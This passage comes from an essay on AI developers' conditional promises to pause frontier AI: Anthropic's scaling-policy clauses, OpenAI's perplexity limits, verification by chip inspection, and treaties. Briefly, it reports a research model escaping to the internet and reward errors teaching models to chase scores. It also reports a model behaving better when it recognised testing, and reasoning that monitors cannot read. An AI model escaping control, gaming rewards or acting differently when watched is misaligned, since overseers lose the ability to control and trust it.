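In March 2026 critics argued that the trigger had already been met. OpenAI's own forecasts gave them some support, since Altman had said that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. But the end of the term was still almost three years away, and Altman was talking about AGI from any developer, whereas the sample trigger requires a better-than-even chance for one particular rival within two years. The critics had a stronger case under the clause's main wording, which says that a rival "comes close". But the clause also requires the rival to be ahead of OpenAI and safe, and OpenAI could dispute both.

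The following month, OpenAI published a new set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It would resume its own work after such a pause, whereas under the assist clause it would stop competing and assist another project.

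The new principles also fit poorly with the idea behind the clause. In the first principle, OpenAI says it will resist the consolidation of power in the hands of a few. If several developers committed their staff and chips to helping one leader, that would consolidate power to an unusual degree, even if the leader were careful. The 2018 Charter already contained this tension, because it also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

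Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The company may now see it that way, but the Charter's status is less certain. OpenAI has told California that the Charter describes its principles, and its website still carried the Charter, with the clause intact, in August 2026, as the California agreement requires. But in a policy document from June, OpenAI (2026) told the public that the five new principles guide its work.

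In an April essay, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he mentioned neither the Charter nor the clause. OpenAI does not appear to have said since then whether the clause still applies.

Altman came closest to an answer in October 2026, when he told employees about three ways the industry might develop AI safely, as The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He favoured an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In another option, the leading developers would in effect merge or pool their results, much as they would if everyone adopted the assist clause. In the third, which he called obviously bad, a single company would shut down everyone else's chips. 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s Chinese account of the talk, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that the first two options would need large-scale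 coordination, and that Altman said OpenAI could not make concessions in the competition for now.

That remark is hard to reconcile with a standing promise to yield, though OpenAI could reply that no rival has yet met the conditions. OpenAI's more recent *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared limits on how capable AI becomes. These limits would not require any developer to step aside for another.

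## AI developers' commitments that depend on their competitors

Anthropic first promised restraint regardless of what its competitors did, and only later made the promise depend on their actions. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for when it will train and release new models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place.

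Under a narrow exception in the policy, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival that was merely lax about safety would not have met this description.

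In October 2024 Anthropic announced a more flexible version of its policy that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A footnote, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), greatly widened the escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

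How much risk Anthropic would add by being as careless as its rivals depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model refuses least, so one developer's safeguards achieve little once a rival sells a model without them. Loss of control is different because each developer's systems can go wrong separately. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If one rival is careless, Anthropic would raise the total risk from 10% to 19% by being careless too. Even with three careless rivals, it would raise the risk from 27% to 34%.

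### A new default

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the general duty to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

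In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave the ambiguity of its tests as a reason. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. It added that governments had moved towards promoting AI and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged were beyond any single company. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

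Ambiguous tests are an odd reason for making a promise depend on competitors, because a developer that can't tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold will find it even harder to judge competitors' models, which it has no inside access to.

| Version | Default | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | None, short of an extreme emergency |
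| October 2024 | No training or release without the required safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| February 2026 | No general duty to delay | Can prevent a duty to delay from arising |

The change also reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax its own rules. Under version 3, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it no longer has to hold back when it doesn't know what they are doing. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to say whether its conditions apply.

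*Time* magazine described the revision as the end of Anthropic's flagship safety pledge. Critics objected that the company had replaced an almost unconditional promise with a conditional one that stops binding it when other developers are careless, which is when the danger is greatest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the new version, defended it on the forum LessWrong, arguing that developers must be able to revise such policies as they learn what works.

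*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. There is little evidence about whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise if doing so had been a heavy burden. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards the policy required, but by its own account the burden was reasonable.

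### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

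The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The matching clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have a highly capable model, or are about to have one, can make strong arguments of that kind. Anthropic must then delay as needed until, as far as it can tell, its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

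A third clause, "general upleveling", applies when a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Take four developers, A, B, C and D. A follows Anthropic's policy and has just built a highly capable model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe.

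| Position of the other three | Duty on A |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay until its safety argument is strong or its lead is gone |
| B is level and demonstrably safe; C and D are far behind | Delay until it matches B |
| All are level and demonstrably safe | Delay until it matches them |
| All are level; B and C are demonstrably safe, D is careless | No duty to delay |
| All are level and safe, but D reveals nothing about its safeguards | No duty to delay |

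In the fourth row, A need not wait even if it is less careful than both B and C, because D's carelessness releases it. Similarly, a single belligerent outside the 1907 Hague convention released all the others from it. In the last row, D's secrecy is enough to release A, even though D is safe.

A rival can also end a developer's duty to delay by catching up. Suppose A leads by nine months and considers any lead over three months significant. If it still has no strong safety argument, it must delay for up to six months. After that, the matching clause applies if the rival behind it is careful, but A can go ahead if the rival is careless. A therefore has to use most of its lead for safety but never has to fall behind. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", so it decides how long the delay would be.

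If all four developers adopted the matching clause, it would have no effect until some of them could already show that their models were safe, because the clause depends on what developers do rather than what they sign. It could hold the last developer to a standard that the other three had already met, but it couldn't get those three to meet it.

### Why "all" is hard to satisfy

Anthropic is released from both duties if there is a close rival that it can't show to be safe. Suppose 90% of close rivals are safe, and Anthropic can confirm this for 90% of the safe ones. The chance that Anthropic can show a given close rival to be safe is then 81%. The table gives the chance that one of the two clauses applies, assuming rivals are independent.

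| Rivals | Each has a 50% chance of being close | All are close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% |
| 3 | 74% | 53% |
| 5 | 61% | 35% |
| 9 | 41% | 15% |

The group-size effect therefore still applies to Anthropic's promise, because each additional developer near the frontier is another that might release Anthropic from it. Developers far behind don't count, which limits the effect. A law requiring every developer to publish its safety arguments would also limit it, since Anthropic could then check many rivals by the same standard. The clause about copying safeguards is easier to trigger with more developers, because only one of them needs to have a good idea, but it is also the only clause that never requires a delay.

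The appendix may already matter, because Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment saying that it did not believe its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

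Neither clause seems likely to require a delay at present, even if Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model. The leading American companies are so close in capability that it would be hard to find clear evidence that no rival will soon follow. The matching clause would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that every one of those rivals could contain the risk.

Anthropic can also change when the clauses apply without rewriting them. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, AI tools that only keep overall progress steady while other sources slow down do not meet the acceleration part of the test, however much the tools contribute. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and the company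 publishes each change.

If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers' models would pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve its published risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument about competitors more visible, but Anthropic can still rely on it.

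### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 resembles Anthropic's 2024 policy more than Anthropic's current one. OpenAI requires certain safeguards by default but may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

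One careless rival is enough to make the adjustment possible. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 27% with three rivals and 61% with nine. The requirement to stay more protective limits the damage, but if every other developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

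Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) is less specific. The company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Its own adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether those organisations adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many must do so or promise to act once they have, so competitors can't tell what would lead it to exercise more restraint.

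### Open offers to pause

Some company leaders have gone further in public statements than in their published policies. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked the question that Hassabis answered with "I think so" in an interview at Davos in January 2026. He added that restraint by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was difficult at the moment. His threshold was therefore close to unanimity among countries as well as companies. He also said only what he would advocate, and the board of Alphabet, which owns his company, might not agree.

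In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, demanding that Hassabis promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. Four months later Hassabis gave an interviewer an answer close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it was not a commitment by the company.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. A pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic also wanted rules on what would start and end a joint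 pause and who would oversee it, but it did not propose how many developers should take part.

In a report that week, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. No company would then have to restrain itself first, but governments would face the same problem with each other.

| Promise | Trigger | Threshold | Force |
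|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead clause | It has or will soon have a highly capable model | No rival close behind | Duty to delay; Anthropic judges and can amend |
| Anthropic's matching clause | Close rivals can make strong safety arguments | All of them | Duty to delay; Anthropic judges and can amend |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | One rival | Permission to lower safeguards, with conditions |
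| Google DeepMind's framework | Others adopt similar procedures | Not stated | A warning that its own adoption may depend on this |
| Hassabis's answer | Others agree to pause | Everyone | A personal view |
| Anthropic's June statement | Others verifiably slow down or pause | Several developers, number not stated | An expectation |

None of these commitments is an assurance contract, because no developer can sign another's promise and no number of signatures would bring one into force. If each of the open offers to pause requires every serious rival to take part, a single major developer that has made no offer is enough to keep all of them from taking effect. Even under a procedure that selects the largest consistent set of promises, such as Reischmann and Oechssler's, nobody would then have to pause.

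Hassabis and Amodei could each make a more useful offer by specifying which developers have to join, how long a pause they would accept and who would decide that the others had stopped. They would risk being held to the offer, but their rivals would know what terms they were being asked to accept.

### Pauses that waited for nobody

OpenAI has paused twice without asking anything of its competitors. On 18 August 2026, as Axios reported, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model reached the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

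Events inside the company triggered these pauses, and no other developer had to join for them to take effect. The pauses were also short compared with the few months that usually separate the leading developers, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a system that had escaped its controls. They show that developers will pause alone when they lose little by it and it protects them too, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer would accept a pause long enough to lose the lead.

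Anthropic's delay of its next AI model by at least six weeks is a better test. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may also have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

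Appendix A did not require this delay, as far as Anthropic has said. The company relied on a freedom that it stated more clearly in April. Anthropic said readers of version 3 had asked for clearer wording. The policy now states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its clauses on competitors do not cover. Rivals can rely on this less than on a duty, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply with its policy.

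In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement does not depend on what competitors do, but its trigger is a change of belief, which outsiders cannot observe. In the same passage, he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

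Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The novelty of the idea may explain part of the difference, but the difference is roughly what one would expect from a company that would hold back further if its rivals had to as well.

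### Pledges by researchers and citizens

Employees could stop work even if their companies would not. Under a May 2026 proposal, researchers would promise to stop once N researchers at each major AI developer had signed the same promise. The separate counts matter because researchers who worry about the dangers are probably spread unevenly across companies. With a single total, most signers might work at the most careful developer, and their strike would mainly slow that company while the others continued.

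But the rule also lets the least willing workforce block the strike for everyone. If five companies each had an independent 70% chance of reaching N, the chance that all five would is only 17%. Researchers who sign publicly might also lose influence or their jobs long before the promise takes effect, so someone would have to keep the names secret until then. N also has to be large enough for a strike to disrupt a company's work. Anthropic said in June that its model wrote more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase, so a strike by programmers may slow a company less each year. The proposal has not led to a joint stoppage.

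OpenAI's staff acted together quickly in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. He was back within days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, which removed most of the risk of signing. Researchers who promised to stop working on frontier AI would have no such offer unless a government or a foundation paid for it.

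More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI, including, according to Fortune, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They did not promise to stop anything themselves. The number of signatures shows that many people inside the leading companies are willing to sign a joint request, which is a much smaller step than going on strike.

Members of the public can also make a threshold pledge, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban on superintelligence. They promise to march in Washington once 100,000 people have made the same promise. The threshold protects them from travelling a long way to join a small crowd, and it stays the same however many people hear of the pledge.

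The pledge does not appear to have reached 100,000. An unconditional statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence passed that number in 2025, but its signers only had to give their names. Nolan reported that just over a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading in November 2026. A lower threshold for a first march would be easier to meet, and a crowd of 10,000 might persuade others that 100,000 was possible.

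## Measuring, verifying and legalising a joint AI pause

Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so, and Hassabis's remark at Davos, can't yet commit the two companies to a joint pause. Neither specifies an event that would start a pause, a way to check that the others have stopped, or a list of companies that must take part. Even if the companies settled these terms, an American court might find their agreement illegal. Since November, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued publicly about which event should start a pause.

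### A limit on how well models predict text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text) across a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for success at tasks such as writing code. Perplexity measures how well the first stage worked. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text, then

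loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69, and better predictors score lower on both.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

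Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI may be close to that range. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703. But *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

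Altman and Brockman took up the idea for OpenAI eight days later. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

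They also left open how many developers must accept a limit before it binds any of them. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind, which suggests a conditional promise. Yet Stanciuc reports that Altman and Pachocki have said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI could satisfy both views by adopting a loose limit unconditionally and offering a stricter one that takes effect once named rivals accept it, but it has not made such an offer.

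### Scores from different rulers

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this does not mean it predicts text three times as well.

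One reason is that each company tests its models on its own private code. Private code makes a good test because a model is unlikely to have seen it in training, whereas it can memorise public text. But some code is much more repetitive than the rest, which makes it easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

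The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

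The difference in test files is harder to fix. An outside body could keep a secret file and test every company's models on it, but it would need access to unreleased models. Or each company could promise that its score on its own file would fall by no more than a fixed amount. This would not need a common file, but it would favour whichever company was ahead when the promise began.

Even one company's curve may not be reliable over several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in how text is split into tokens. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it has little private text for testing.

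### What a cap on pretraining would miss

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. The losses in the table below can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
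|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still have a very capable model.

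Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap would slow progress, using data from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years. Ivanov presents this as the most a cap could slow progress, since developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining.

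Kaplan expects that shift and thinks it could be dangerous. A company that had reached the cap could take a smaller pretrained model and do much more reinforcement learning on it. It could also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the cap would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

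As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but this is weak support, as Kaplan partly admits. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the test.

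OpenAI, however, has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring AI systems to improve as well. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training is riskier to leave uncapped. They could cap both stages, but nobody has proposed a simple measure for the second.

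A company could also make its perplexity look worse without weakening its products, for example by changing how it ends pretraining or adding a training goal. It would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low perplexity. It would lose more by making a finished model score worse on a broad set of tests, because it would have to weaken the product or lie about it.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add three other measures: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using all four would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. If developers had to hold back whenever any one measure passed its limit, they would have to negotiate a limit for each and could dispute any of the results.

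### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls their scheme the most developed proposal for a pause. It works as follows:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
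3. The other developers receive notice and pause their work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

In this scheme, one developer's failed test pauses all of them, whereas under Anthropic's matching clause, one careless rival can release Anthropic from its duty to delay. If each developer's models have an independent 20% chance of failing in a given year, at least one developer fails in 49% of years with three developers and in 89% of years with ten. Adding developers therefore leads to more pauses, as long as all of them comply. But a careful developer would also lose more time to other companies' failures and might decide to leave.

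The scheme also affects how honestly companies test. A developer that finds a danger and stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. If its rivals must stop too, it loses much less by reporting the danger honestly. It still loses something, because developers further behind may have no similar models to pause. A four-month pause would cut a six-month lead over such a rival to two months.

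Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low |
| Joint agreement | They promised each other | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but uncertain |
| Legal duty | A regulator can penalise them | Very low |

When a pause is voluntary, each developer fears being the only one to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The call gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Felstead argues that no company could be confident the others would follow.

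The auditor version could become a true assurance contract. The auditor would collect signed contracts that took effect only once, say, five named developers had signed. It would then run the tests and tell all five when to stop, so no developer would have to judge its rivals' models.

### What inspectors could see

If every developer in a pause checks every other one, five developers need 20 sets of checks and ten need 90. A shared auditor cuts those totals to five and ten. Fewer people also see each company's secrets, but the other developers have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

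METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access to the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers. A rival deciding whether to stay in a pause would have had to rely mostly on METR's judgement.

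In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it uses its computing power. It has promised to admit outside evaluators, who will also monitor these figures. They could probably tell whether a large project had stopped, but only at companies that had let them in.

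Computing power is easier to observe from outside, because training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking these resources. The method depends on scale being the main source of new capabilities.

That assumption has weakened. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Laws in California and New York use that threshold to define frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer may in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding the threshold. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

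Lower thresholds cover more models but are harder to enforce. The figures in the table are for a three-month training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do.

| Calculations in one training run | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

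A site drawing 45 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. One drawing less than half a megawatt could fit inside an ordinary office building, and many more organisations could afford it.

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to confirm that the run had produced that model. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

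Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a secret project uses 1% of a developer's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the developer owns 100,000 chips or a million. Checking five developers would take 1,500 inspections, and checking fifty would take 15,000. Detecting a project that used only 0.1% of the chips would take about ten times as many.

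More developers also mean more false alarms, any of which could end the pause if a single breach releases everyone.

Chip inspections work best for pretraining, where thousands of chips work together on one task for weeks. Much of reinforcement learning involves a model generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. If a cap on perplexity pushed developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, progress would shift to a stage that inspectors find harder to recognise.

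Inspectors would find it even harder to detect research that needs few chips. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a reply to Davidmanheim's post that limits on training leave developers free to keep improving their methods, so progress could jump when the limits end. Stein-Perlman would instead cap computing power or, failing that, delay the use of new models.

### Who would have to join

The number of developers that must join a pause depends on what it restricts. Only a few companies can pretrain a model near the frontier, but many more can improve an open-weight model with reinforcement learning, as Ivanov's figures suggest they have been doing. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A limit on pretraining could therefore work with few members, while a limit on all further improvement would need very many. This gives negotiators a reason to start with pretraining, despite Kaplan's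 objections.

If a pause were to last longer than the American lead, even the short list would have to include Chinese companies. Some of them publish open-weight models, so a pause that left them out would also let anyone else build on their progress.

On 29 September, the American government brought companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to the White House to sign an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they voluntarily accepted internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. The accord might supply auditors for a pause, but it does not commit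 anyone to pausing. Altman has suggested that the companies discuss perplexity as part of the standards they agreed to develop under the accord.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to help build tools that would be more useful for a pause, because governments could use them to inspect companies that refuse to let auditors in and to negotiate with other governments. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about whether one was already necessary could sign it.

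Governments may find it easier to promise restraint than to verify it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little, since neither wanted to hand that decision to AI. The agreement also gave them no way to inspect each other's command systems. A pause in AI training would require both countries to give up more, and it would need inspections, which this agreement lacked.

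The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. It relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and inspectors would track chips and their use. Bringing in these two indispensable members is far easier than bringing in the 44 states that can each block the test-ban treaty, though either country could still hold out for better terms.

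A treaty could also make both the United States and China necessary by requiring its members to hold a minimum share of computing power before it enters into force. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Montreal's two-thirds rule, applied to computing power, would let a treaty enter into force with the United States alone. A threshold of 88% would require both countries, because without either one the total would be 85% or less. The two together hold about 90%, so the remaining states could not block the treaty even if they all refused to join. Negotiators would need to base the shares on figures from a past date, as they did at Montreal.

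### When a pause becomes an illegal agreement

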